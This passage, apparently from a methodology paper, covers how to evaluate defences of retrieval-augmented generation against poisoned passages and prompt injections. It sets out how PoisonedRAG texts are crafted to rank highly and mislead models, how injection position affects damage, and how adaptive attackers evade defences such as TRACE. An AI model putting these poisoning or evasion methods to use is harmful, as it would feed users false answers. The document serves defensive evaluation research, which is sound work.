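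A system that ignored its passages would have a certified accuracy equal to its closed-book accuracy, however many passages the attacker controlled. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, that would be 30%, compared with 26% and 29% for the two versions of RobustRAG against a single corrupted passage. It would be a poor system, since it would also get only 30% right with no attack, but the comparison shows why certified accuracy should be reported with closed-book accuracy. On RealtimeQA, ignoring the passages would give 8%, while RobustRAG's two versions reached 38% and 37%. The RealtimeQA result is therefore much better evidence that the defence protects what the passages contribute.

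The prompt can make closed-book accuracy misleadingly low. On the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B scored 9% without passages, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The prompt offered a fifth option, "No information found", and instructed the model to choose one of the other four only given clear evidence. Without passages there was no evidence, so the fifth option was the natural response to most questions. The 9% therefore reflects both the model's knowledge and how often it chose one of the four answers.

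Other models' scores support this explanation. Llama 2 7B scored 21% on the same multiple-choice questions, well above Mistral-7B, but only 2% when it had to write the answer, compared with Mistral-7B's 8%. GPT-3.5 scored 8% on the multiple-choice version, whereas GPT-3, an older model, scored 44.9% when Kasai and colleagues tested it on a larger set of RealtimeQA questions without the fifth option.

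The closed-book prompt for written answers also told the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, so the 8% and 30% may be too low as well. Requiring an answer to every question is a better way to measure what a model remembers. A second run that lets the model decline is still useful because it is closer to how a deployed system would behave.

Larger models from 2024 could already answer many of the questions in Natural Questions and most of those in TriviaQA without retrieved passages. The table gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured by string matching, with no passages and with ten from the web. The scores on Natural Questions probably understate how many questions the models could answer, because its lists of accepted answers are so short.

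| Model | Natural Questions, no passages | Natural Questions, ten passages | TriviaQA, no passages | TriviaQA, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.1 | 44.4 | 82.0 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44.8 | 42.7 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Mistral Large | 46.8 | 43.1 | 79.5 | 77.4 |
| Mistral Nemo (12B) | 29.8 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

Retrieval lowered the three large models' accuracy on both sets, even without an attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models could already answer these questions without retrieval and that unhelpful passages led to wrong answers. On BioASQ and PopQA, where the models could answer fewer questions on their own, retrieval raised accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.0% on BioASQ and from 29.8% to 36.0% on PopQA.

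All four models date from 2024. The flagship models of 2026 probably know at least as many of these answers, because both sets have been public for years, but a model's release date is only a rough guide. In Cao and colleagues' study, o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored lower without passages than Mistral Large. Experimenters therefore need to measure closed-book accuracy for each model they test. Unless that accuracy is low, a test on TriviaQA mostly measures whether passages can mislead the model on questions it could already answer. That risk is real, but it differs from the risk of an attacker corrupting information that the model can get only from its passages.

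### How much retrieval changes before an attack

Retrieval can change many individual answers while barely changing average accuracy. On Wang and colleagues' 1,000 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.5% without passages and 55.5% with them, but for 19.2% of the questions exactly one of the two answers was right. In these conflicts, the answer without passages was right 47.4% of the time and the answer with passages 52.6%.

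| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 45.4% | 9.1% |
| Wrong without passages | 10.1% | 35.4% |

Only about a tenth of the questions directly test whether a defence protects information from the passages. For another 45.4%, a correct answer under attack could come from memory. The 35.4% that the model gets wrong with or without passages add little except noise. Reporting robust accuracy separately for these groups takes no extra work once the experimenter has run the system under both conditions.

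A model that can answer a question from memory may still get it wrong when given passages. Wang and colleagues also tested Claude on part of RGB, a benchmark for retrieval with noisy passages. With five unhelpful passages per question, its accuracy was more than 50 points lower than with no passages. A closed-book score therefore shows only how many answers could survive an attack through memory, so measuring the number that survive also requires running the undefended system under attack.

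The baseline matters most for defences that deliberately use the model's memory. AstuteRAG prompts the model to write a passage from memory, groups that passage and the retrieved ones by whether they agree, and picks the most reliable answer. In Wang and colleagues' test with Claude, it chose correctly in about 80% of the conflicts. AstuteRAG does worse when the model has little relevant knowledge. In the ReliabilityRAG evaluation with Mistral-7B and no attack, it matched the undefended system on Natural Questions at 56.2%, but scored 43% against 64% on RealtimeQA. With GPT-4o-mini, the drop was also larger on RealtimeQA than on Natural Questions, though with Llama 3.2 3B there was no drop on either.

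Cao and colleagues measured the same kind of instability more systematically. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, and ASQA, which asks for longer answers to ambiguous questions. They tested 11 models with two retrievers, six numbers of passages from 5 to 100, and three orders: the retriever's own, its reverse and a random one. From the results they calculated three measures:

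- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the score with passages is at least as high as the score without them.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which the score is at least as high as with every smaller number of passages.
- Retrieval order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a question's scores across the three orders.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with no passages, five passages and 25 passages, but wrongly with ten. Its no-degradation rate for that question is two out of three, because only the answer with ten passages is worse than the answer without passages. Its size robustness is one out of two, because it did worse with ten passages than with five, but at least as well with 25 as with either five or ten. If the model is right in two of the three passage orders, σ is 0.47 and the order score is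 0.06. An average order score of 90% therefore means that the order changed whether the answer was right in about one case in ten.

All 11 models scored above 80% on all three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call this surprisingly robust, while Wang and colleagues describe imperfect retrieval as quite harmful, but their numbers are closer than these descriptions suggest. In Wang and colleagues' data, Claude lost 9.1% of the questions when given passages, a no-degradation rate of about 91%. Cao and colleagues found that Mistral Large lost about 14%, and estimated that keeping those answers would raise its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

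The no-degradation rate is easy to misread because passages can't worsen an answer that was already wrong without them. A model that answered every question wrong without passages would score 100%. This is why larger models often scored lower on this measure than smaller ones, and why the rate should appear next to closed-book accuracy.

High scores on these measures also don't show that a system can resist an attacker, which Cao and colleagues didn't set out to test. Their results are more useful for estimating how often answers change without an attack. Some of that variation may come from the scoring, since their LLM judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 93% of a sample of 2,000 answers. An experimenter can measure the variation in a particular system by shuffling the uncorrupted passages, running the test again and counting the questions whose score changes. If shuffling changes the score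 for 8% of the questions and a corrupted passage changes it for 10%, most of the attack's apparent effect could be ordinary variation.

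## Inserting the corrupted passages

The measured damage from an attack depends heavily on how the experimenter inserts the corrupted passages. Zou and colleagues ran their poisoning attack on Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 88% of questions from Natural Questions. Tan and colleagues used the same attack on the same model and benchmark and got 45%. The two teams scored responses differently, but the number of corrupted passages probably explains most of the gap. Nearly all of the five retrieved passages were false in the first test, compared with only one of eight in the second.

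### The PoisonedRAG protocol

Zou and colleagues took questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection whose web documents were gathered through Bing. They ran the attack on ten randomly chosen questions from each dataset, then repeated this with new questions until they had 100 per dataset. All the questions had specific, factual answers. The last two columns of the table are for PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023.

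| Question set | Texts in the corpus | Questions available | Right answers, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 7,405 | 80% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 83% | 91% |

GPT-4 wrote a wrong answer for each question, and the researchers replaced any that matched the gold answer. GPT-4 then wrote five texts of about 30 words supporting each wrong answer. To check each text, a model answered the question after reading that text alone. If it didn't give the wrong answer, GPT-4 rewrote the text, for up to 50 attempts. Most texts needed only one to three attempts. Because of this check, nearly all the planted texts had already misled a model before the test began.

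The researchers added the texts to the corpus and let the retriever pick the five passages most similar to the question. They used substring matching, which counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. They also read the responses of five models to two versions of the attack on Natural Questions. Substring matching gave a higher success rate than the human check in eight of ten comparisons, by up to eight points.

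PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer more often than it had given the right one before the attack. This is less surprising given that on Natural Questions the planted texts took 96% of the retrieved places, so the model rarely received an uncorrupted passage. The experiment shows that an attacker can fill the search results with planted texts, but it can't test RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG, which both need most of the retrieved passages to be uncorrupted. To test them with the same questions, a team can include just one of the five planted texts among uncorrupted passages.

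Tan and colleagues report the same numbers as Zou and colleagues but exchange the dataset names, giving MS MARCO 5,233,329 texts and 7,405 questions, and HotpotQA 8,841,823 texts and 6,980 questions. Zou and colleagues' text and table agree on the sizes, so the mistake is almost certainly in the later paper. It is probably a labelling error that didn't affect the experiments.

### Getting into the results

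Each PoisonedRAG text has one part that makes it resemble the question, so that the retriever ranks it highly, and another that states the false answer. Zou and colleagues compared these texts with simpler ones. The table shows the results for PaLM 2 on Natural Questions, with five texts planted and five retrieved.

| Planted text | Share of places taken | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question and states the false answer | 96% | 97% |
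| States the false answer only | 48% | 69% |
| Gives an instruction that includes the question | 73% | 62% |
| Resembles the question only | 100% | 3% |

False statements not adapted to the retriever filled about half the places in the retrieved results. They filled 36% on MS MARCO but 99% on HotpotQA, so this step is much harder on some question sets than on others.

Most tests of defences skip this step. This makes for a fair comparison of defences that act after retrieval, because each is tested on the same passage at the same rank, but the results don't measure the risk to a deployed system.

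The attacker's chances also depend on how users word their questions. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the questions from Natural Questions, the planted texts made up 83% of the retrieved texts and the success rate fell from 97% to 87%. A large corpus gave little protection, as the attack still succeeded on 95% of these questions when the corpus was a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia split into 21,015,324 texts.

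### Kinds of corruption

A poisoned passage gives the model false evidence alongside the uncorrupted passages, whereas a prompt injection works only if the model follows an instruction in a passage. A filter that looks for instructions may stop the injection and miss the false statement. Designers therefore need to test a defence against both attacks, unless they claim it works against only one. Tan and colleagues, for example, designed PRA-RAG mainly for poisoned passages.

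The tests also included an attack that tries to make the system refuse to answer. This attack has no target answer, so the usual attack success rate doesn't apply. The experimenter can instead count the questions that the system answered before the attack but refuses afterwards.

The experimenter must also decide whether the attacker adds a passage or alters an existing one. Suppose two of ten passages support the right answer. If the attacker adds a false passage that displaces an irrelevant one, the correct passages still outnumber it two to one. If the attacker instead alters one of the two correct passages, one correct passage and one false passage remain. A lightly edited passage will probably also keep its rank, so the attacker doesn't need to get a new passage retrieved. This threat is realistic for a wiki, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously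 edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

In the threat model that Shen and colleagues use for ReliabilityRAG, the corrupted passage replaces the passage at its position. An attack on position 1 removes the top-ranked uncorrupted passage, which is often the most useful, while an attack on position 10 usually removes little useful information. A drop in accuracy at position 1 may come partly from the missing passage, so the control with a harmless passage matters most there.

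### Stating the number of corrupted passages

Attack success rates against Vicuna-7B with no defence show how much the number of corrupted passages matters on all three question sets.

| Question set | Five texts planted, five passages retrieved | One of eight passages poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 88% | 45% |
| HotpotQA | 94% | 43% |
| MS MARCO | 89% | 33% |

Tan and colleagues describe the setting in the last column as a poisoning rate of 20%, rounded down to a whole number of passages. With eight passages, 20% is 1.6, so they corrupted one, which is 12.5%. With 20 passages, a 20% rate means four corrupted passages.

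They also report results for a 10% rate with eight passages, which would round down to no corrupted passages. They seem to have inserted one anyway, so "one of eight" would have been clearer. Their method computes a bound on how far corruption can shift the content passed to the model. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, this bound was 1.28 in this test, close to the 1.23 at the 20% rate and well above the 0.79 with no attack.

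The number of corrupted passages can also determine whether a defence appears to work. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called TRACE on the PoisonedRAG questions and texts. TRACE finds the words that most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across several passages. Using the same thresholds, it detected 88.1% of attacks when all five passages were poisoned, 23.0% when three were and 10.0% when one was. It also raised false alarms on 13.2% of the questions with only uncorrupted passages, so its alarms were not useful for detecting a single poisoned passage.

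Lower thresholds raised detection of a single poisoned passage to 68.4%, presumably with more false alarms. Chen and colleagues say they haven't validated TRACE for such attacks, and argue that an attacker who plants fewer texts also succeeds less often. Success rates do fall, but the 33–45% rates in the table are still high. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack designed to work with only one text per question, and reports that it outperforms earlier attacks.

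### The position of the corrupted passage

Shen and colleagues placed one prompt injection at different positions among the retrieved passages. The table gives the undefended systems' accuracy on the 100 RealtimeQA questions.

| Model | Ten passages, no attack | First | Last | Fifty passages, no attack | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64 | 49 | 12 | 67 | 41 | 20 | 9 |
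| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 | 48 | 13 | 62 | 39 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77 | 49 | 64 | 71 | 44 | 66 | 55 |

With ten passages, Mistral-7B lost 15 points when the injection came first and 52 when it came last, while GPT-4o-mini lost 28 and 13 respectively. Testing only the last position would therefore suggest that GPT-4o-mini resists injections far better than Mistral-7B, and testing only the first would suggest the opposite. Shen and colleagues suggest that models differ in which part of the prompt they give the most weight to, and that Mistral-7B gives the most weight to the end.

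Which injection position does more damage can depend on the task, even for the same model. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini again did worse with the injection first (31.2%) than last (41.0%), but on biographies it did far worse with the injection last.

The injection's position also changes how useful a defence looks. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, RobustRAG scored 53% with the injection first and 55% with it last, but its advantage over the undefended system grew from 4 points to 43. InstructRAG with Llama 3.2 3B did much worse than no defence when the injection came first (7% against 48%) and slightly better when it came last (15% against 13%).

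A reasonable minimum is to test the corrupted passage in the first, middle and last positions and report each result separately. An average would hide the worst case, which matters most if an attacker can choose the position. If attackers' passages mostly appear at the bottom of the list, as Shen and colleagues assume for web search, the last position deserves more weight.

Rank and prompt order are also separate settings, although most tests change both together. An undefended model receives only the order of the passages in its prompt, while ReliabilityRAG also uses their rank to break ties. Reversing the prompt order without changing the ranks would show whether rank or prompt order causes an effect.

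### Attacks that are too weak to compare defences

An attack that barely harms the undefended system can't show whether a defence works. GPT-4o-mini answered 66.6% of the 500 questions from Natural Questions correctly with ten passages and no attack. Suppose a poisoned passage at position 10 lowers this to 63.6%, a loss of 15 questions. RobustRAG scored only 60.4% with this model before any attack, so it would rank below the undefended system even if it blocked every poisoned passage. ReliabilityRAG scored 66.0% without an attack, so it would lead the undefended system by only 2.4 points if it blocked them all. The ranking would mostly reflect how much accuracy each defence loses when there is no attack.

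The results were similar on RealtimeQA with GPT-4o-mini and fifty passages. An injection in the middle of the list lowered the undefended system from 71% to 66% and RobustRAG from 66% to 61%. Both lost five points, so RobustRAG showed no protective effect in this test. When Shen and colleagues moved the injection to the first position, RobustRAG scored 63% and the undefended system 44%.

An experimenter should therefore run the undefended system first and check that the attack does substantial damage. If it doesn't, moving the corrupted passage, making it more convincing or adding a second one may strengthen the attack. The weak result is still worth reporting because it suggests that the model resists this particular attack without a defense.

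### Choosing the false answer

A badly chosen target answer can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. Zou and colleagues list some of the questions they took from Natural Questions, and four of these show the main problems. The target answers in the table are invented examples.

| Question | Right answer | Bad target | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme? | Lalo Schifrin | Mozart | Too implausible, so the model may reject it without help from a defence |
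| When did the iPhone SE come out? | 2016 | 2020 | Also true, because Apple released a second iPhone SE that year |
| What is the most stable mineral at the earth's surface? | quartz | quartzite | Contains the right answer, so a substring match scores it as both correct and a successful attack |
| Which letter does the Atlantic resemble? | S | C | Appears in the words "Atlantic Ocean", so a substring match that ignores capitals finds it in many honest responses |

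The manual check in the PoisonedRAG protocol removed only targets that were the same as the gold answer, so it could have missed all four of these. The risk that a target is true is particularly high on Natural Questions, where more than half of the questions have another defensible answer.

Most of the checks take little effort. The experimenter can find implausible targets by giving the tested model the corrupted passage alone. If the model still doesn't return the target, either the target is implausible or the passage is unconvincing. Zou and colleagues ran this check while writing their passages, but a passage that misleads one model may not mislead another, so the experimenter needs to repeat the check for each model.

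To find target answers that are true, the experimenter can search for them in the honest passages and compare them with the *AmbigQA* answer lists. Someone has to read the passage matches, because some will be harmless mentions. Checking whether the target contains any accepted answer, or any accepted answer contains the target, catches cases like "quartzite". A short target needs a whole-word match or an LLM judge.

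Running the system without an attack also exposes faulty targets, and the PoisonedRAG experiments include a similar baseline. When all five passages resembled the question but contained no answer, PaLM 2's responses still included the target for 3% of questions on Natural Questions, 6% on HotpotQA and 2% on MS MARCO. Chance matches and faulty targets could both contribute to these rates. The rates are low enough that most targets must have worked as intended, but a defence that reduces attack success to 3% on Natural Questions may already have reached the baseline.

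Experimenters should replace bad targets before they test any defence, because removing questions after seeing the results may unintentionally favour one system.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most evaluations use fixed attacks, which the attacker prepares without knowing what the defence does. A real attacker may read the defence's paper or code and write passages to get around it, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. Scores against fixed attacks usually overstate how well a defence would withstand adaptive ones.

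In the PoisonedRAG experiments, Zou and colleagues reversed the order of the two parts of their corrupted texts, and the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 96%. A filter that recognised the original order could block every text in the standard test, but an attacker who knew about the filter could defeat it by swapping the parts, with almost no drop in the success rate.

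Real defences rely on less superficial signs, but an attacker can study those too. TRACE looks for an answer that recurs in similar words, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing the target may evade it. The analysis of PRA-RAG assumes that combinations of passages containing a corrupted one differ measurably from clean combinations. Tan and colleagues note that no method of this type can guarantee a clean selection without this difference, and that publishing their code may expose the system to adaptive attacks.

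ReliabilityRAG depends on its contradiction detector, which is about 91% accurate on a standard test but 70% accurate on one made deliberately difficult. Shen and colleagues therefore allow for a higher error rate on malicious answers in their proof. They also argue that an attacker can't avoid contradiction entirely, because a false answer is useful only if it differs from the honest ones. This argument is convincing when the attacker wants to replace one product or name with another, but less so when the false answer is close to the true one.

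To test this, the experimenter can give a separate team the defence's code and let it revise its passages on one set of questions, with a fixed number of attempts. The team then writes passages for new questions in the same way, and the experimenter scores the defence on those. The team should control the same number of passages as the attacker in the fixed test, so that any further drop in the score comes from knowing the defence. For ReliabilityRAG, the experimenter can start by measuring how often the detector misses the contradiction between the planted answer and the answers from uncorrupted passages. The team can publish the scores and a general description of its method without releasing the passages.

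An adaptive test could also show how much of the gap between RobustRAG's robust accuracy and its much lower certified accuracy comes from weak attacks and how much comes from a conservative proof.

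## Scoring short answers when the gold answers are imperfect

The scoring rule and the gold answers can both be wrong, and the resulting errors in measured accuracy can be larger than the differences between defences against corrupted passages. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-marked responses to 301 NQ-Open questions by hand, and one model's accuracy rose from 12.6% to 71.4%.

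### Five scoring rules

Besides exact match, substring match and LLM judges, researchers have two other ways of scoring short answers:

- Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If p is the share of the response's words that match the gold answer and r is the share of the gold answer's words that match the response, the score is 2pr/(p + r). A word that occurs once in the gold answer can match only once. Like exact match, token F1 ignores capitals, punctuation and articles.
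- Entailment scoring compares what the two answers imply. Yao and Barbosa (2024), in *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, have a language model combine the question with each answer to make a statement. The response gets one point if its statement implies the gold statement or follows from it.

One NQ-Open question asks when the 50th star was added to the United States flag. Suppose the only gold answer is "July 4, 1960" and the attacker's target is "July 4, 1959", when the 49-star flag became official. The entailment and judge columns show the verdicts those methods would give if they made no mistakes.

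| Response | Exact match | Token F1 | Substring match | Entailment | LLM judge | Contains the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 4, 1960 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1960 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| It was added on 4 July 1960 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| July 4, 1959 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| July 4, 1960, not July 4, 1959 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| July 4, 1959, not July 4, 1960 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
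| July 4, 1959 or July 4, 1960 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Token F1 scores the attacker's date higher than three correct responses because the date shares two of its three words with the gold answer. A good target answer usually resembles the right one, so token F1 is a poor measure for corruption tests.

Substring matching counts three of the responses as both correct and successfully attacked, although only one of them gives the right date. If accuracy and attack success rate add up to more than 100%, some responses must have been counted as both, but this can also happen when the total is lower. Entailment scoring accepts "July 4, 1959 or July 4, 1960" because it follows from the true date. It would also accept "in the twentieth century", so a defence that made answers vaguer would see little drop in its score.

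An LLM judge can handle all these cases if its instructions cover them. Under the grading prompt in *ListQA* (2026), a response is incorrect if any factual statement in it contradicts the gold answer. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) uses a prompt with a third label, "not attempted", which separates refusals from wrong answers. A corruption test also needs a label for responses that give the attacker's answer as true and another for responses that leave open whether the attacker's answer or the gold answer is right. Each response then gets only one label, so none is counted twice.

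### Audits from 2020 to 2024

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) reports a check of 150 Natural Questions responses that exact match had marked wrong. They came from T5, a Google model that answered without passages. Only 93 were wrong. Another 20 worded a gold answer differently, 20 gave a correct answer missing from the gold list, and 17 were for questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source page. For example, "Florida" was the only gold answer for where the US launches space shuttles, so the name of a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center scored zero. Correcting for these cases raised T5's estimated accuracy to 57.8%, from about 35% under exact match. Roberts and colleagues didn't check the responses marked correct, so the audit shows only how often exact match was too strict.

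Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems to their 301 questions. Two of the researchers marked each answer without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a gold answer, and a third settled their 202 disagreements. The table gives the accuracy of four systems under exact match, an LLM judge and the human markers. InstructGPT was the judge and also answered the questions without passages.

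| System | Exact match | InstructGPT as judge | Human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 77.1 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, shown 64 example answers first | 33.9 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR, which copies its answer from a passage | 45.9 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| EMDR², which writes an answer from 50 passages | 53.2 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT with examples ranked 11th of the 12 systems under exact match but first under human marking. Without examples, it wrote full sentences, which almost never match a gold answer exactly. Exact match penalised DPR least because DPR copies short phrases, as the annotators did.

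The human markers accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half had the same meaning as a gold answer, and a fifth answered questions with several acceptable answers. Another 15% were either more specific or less specific than the gold answer, and 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong gold answer. 10% contained a gold answer inside a longer explanation, so substring match would have fixed only a small part of the problem.

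The InstructGPT judge rejected 149 of these 493 answers. It also made the opposite mistake, accepting 30 of InstructGPT's own long responses that contained unsupported claims and that people had marked wrong. GPT-4 accepted only 9 of them. An attack can produce this kind of fluent explanation built around a false fact.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, tested three automatic scorers on five systems' responses to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions and 1,938 from TriviaQA. Yao and Barbosa later tested entailment scoring on the same responses. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions responses for which each scorer's verdict differed from the human one. The string match was an exact match for Fusion-in-Decoder, which produces very short answers, and a substring match for the other systems. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are.

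| Scorer | Fusion-in-Decoder | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | 10.3 | 15.2 | 19.7 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| BERTScore | 24.9 | 30.5 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 32.5 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 6.4 | 15.9 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 30.5 |
| Entailment, using GPT-3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 11.9 |
| A second person | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The GPT-3.5 judge was the best automatic scorer for the shortest answers but nearly the worst for Bing Chat's long answers. It ranked Bing Chat last of the five systems, although people ranked it first. Asking the judge to reason step by step cut its error rate on Bing Chat to 19.6%, but asking it to explain its verdict raised the rate to 44.4%. A small change to the prompt could have changed the ranking.

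Entailment scoring was more consistent across systems, with error rates between 7.5% and 11.9%. These results came from GPT-3.5, which is now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current judges perform. The comparison is still useful because both methods used the same model, and breaking the task into smaller steps helped on long answers.

On TriviaQA, the string match had an error rate of only 8% to 10%, consistent with that dataset's longer lists of accepted answers. It rarely marked a wrong answer correct on either dataset. However, none of these systems was under attack. An attack can lead a model to mention both the correct answer and the false one, so a substring match may accept wrong answers more often in a corruption test.

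### Newer LLM judges

LLM judges have improved, but their agreement with people still depends on the task. For *EnronQA* (2025), a set of questions about emails, a researcher checked 100 answers the judge had accepted and 100 it had rejected, and disagreed with the judge on two in each group. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% agreement on factual questions with a single answer.

Agreement was lower on subjects with less clear-cut answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests systems on questions about legislation, the judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, often because it lacked detail. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 was more lenient than people when grading a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2. Its average mark for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people.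 The weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because judges can be too strict or too lenient, an agreement rate alone doesn't show how they will affect a defence's score.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared scorers on four reading-comprehension datasets. Human verdicts correlated at 0.22 with exact match, 0.40 with token F1 and 0.85 with Qwen 2.5 72B, the best of three language-model judges. The judges did well on numbers and worse on answers such as job titles, and they showed no bias towards answers from their own model. The researchers also dropped 39 of the 200 questions they sampled because the gold answer was wrong. Defence papers use other datasets, but even an accurate judge can't make up for wrong gold answers.

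Judges can also ignore the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced gold answers with false ones and asked 13 models to grade responses against them. A judge following its instructions would accept any response that matched the false reference. On NQ-Open, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict 97.6% of the time with true references but only 64.2% with false ones chosen at random from answers of the same type. Most errors were rejections of responses that matched the false reference. Accuracy barely dropped when the new reference agreed with what the judge already believed, so the judges were probably relying on their own knowledge.

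This matters for the attack success rate, because the judge must decide whether a response matches an answer that is false by design. Attackers usually choose plausible false answers, and Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested references of this kind. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 96.9% to 83.9% on them. Half the responses matched the reference, so if all its errors were on those, it rejected about a third of them. A judge that did this would miss about a third of successful attacks and make systems look safer than they are.

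GPT-5 did much better, falling only from 99.5% to 98.3%. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may be more prone to this bias, based partly on a related task in which conflicting information hurt GPT-5.2 most. The GPT-5 result is better evidence because it measures judging directly, but it covers only one model. As with biographies, experimenters can test their own judge on responses known to repeat the attacker's answer. They should ask the judge whether each response states that answer, not whether the response is correct.

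### Gold answers that have gone out of date

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how many gold answers are outdated. They used a language model to find questions whose answers can change, then searched the web in July 2025 for the current answers. The last column of the table is the product of the two measured shares. BoolQ pairs yes/no questions with passages, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and SelfAware tests whether models recognise what they don't know.

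| Benchmark | Questions whose answers can change | Outdated share of those questions | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The outdated share is higher for TriviaQA than for Natural Questions, but it applies to far fewer questions. All these figures are approximate because a wrong search result can make a correct gold answer look outdated. People checked 105 search results and judged about 90% of them accurate.

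Other estimates of how many answers can change are higher. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise questions whose answers can change. It flagged 18% of a 500-question subset of Natural Questions and 6% for TriviaQA. These shares may be too high, since on their own data the classifier wrongly flagged stable questions twice as often as it missed changeable ones. Wang, Cheng and colleagues removed 590 of 3,610 questions (16%) from Natural Questions and 62 of 2,000 (3%) from TriviaQA because the answers changed over time or were clearly wrong.

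One question in Natural Questions asks which city is hosting the next Winter Olympics. The gold answer is Beijing. Pletenev and colleagues give Milan as the answer in 2025, but that has also been out of date since the Milan Games in February 2026. An experimenter who updates a gold answer without recording the date will have the same problem a few years later.

Jiang and colleagues also estimated how often models lose credit for giving the current answer. Their estimate for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions is 24.1% of the questions whose answers can change, or about 2.5% of the whole set. This is probably too high. Only 24.2% of the changeable questions had outdated gold answers, so the model would have had to give the current answer to almost every one of those, yet it answered only 37% of the changeable questions correctly. Some of the apparent losses must come from inconsistent matching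 between answers.

A RAG system with live search should find current answers more often than these models, which answered from memory. The problem is smaller with old passages. When Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the passages that come with BoolQ, its responses agreed more with the old gold answers than with current facts. Without the passages, its responses agreed slightly more with current facts. This is another reason to use passages from the same period as the gold answers.

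An LLM judge can make the scores harder to interpret. If the judge ignores an outdated reference, it may accept the answer that was current when it was trained. Two judges with different training cutoffs could then give different scores to the same responses.

*HoH* (2025) describes a benchmark that keeps each old answer and marks it as outdated when a fact changes. In a corruption test, the same record would help distinguish a system that repeated an outdated fact from one that repeated a fact the attacker made up.

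### When label errors cancel

Suppose a test has 500 questions and 40 of them (8%) have faulty gold answers: 20 have lists that omit a correct answer, and 20 have answers that are out of date. Under attack, the undefended system actually answers 240 questions correctly (48%) and the defended one 300 (60%), a true gap of 12 points.

Suppose each system gives eight correct answers that the incomplete lists omit. On the outdated questions, each gives seven current answers, which are marked wrong, and five old answers, which are marked right. Each system therefore loses credit for 15 correct answers and gains it for five wrong ones. Their measured scores of 46% and 58% are both two points too low, but the gap between them is still 12 points.

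The errors cancel only because both systems respond to these 40 questions the same way. The next table keeps the undefended system at 46% and the defended system's true accuracy at 60%, and changes only how the defended system answers the questions with faulty gold answers.

| Effect of the defence | Correct answers marked wrong | Old answers marked right | Defended score | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
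| None on these questions | 15 | 5 | 58.0% | 12.0 |
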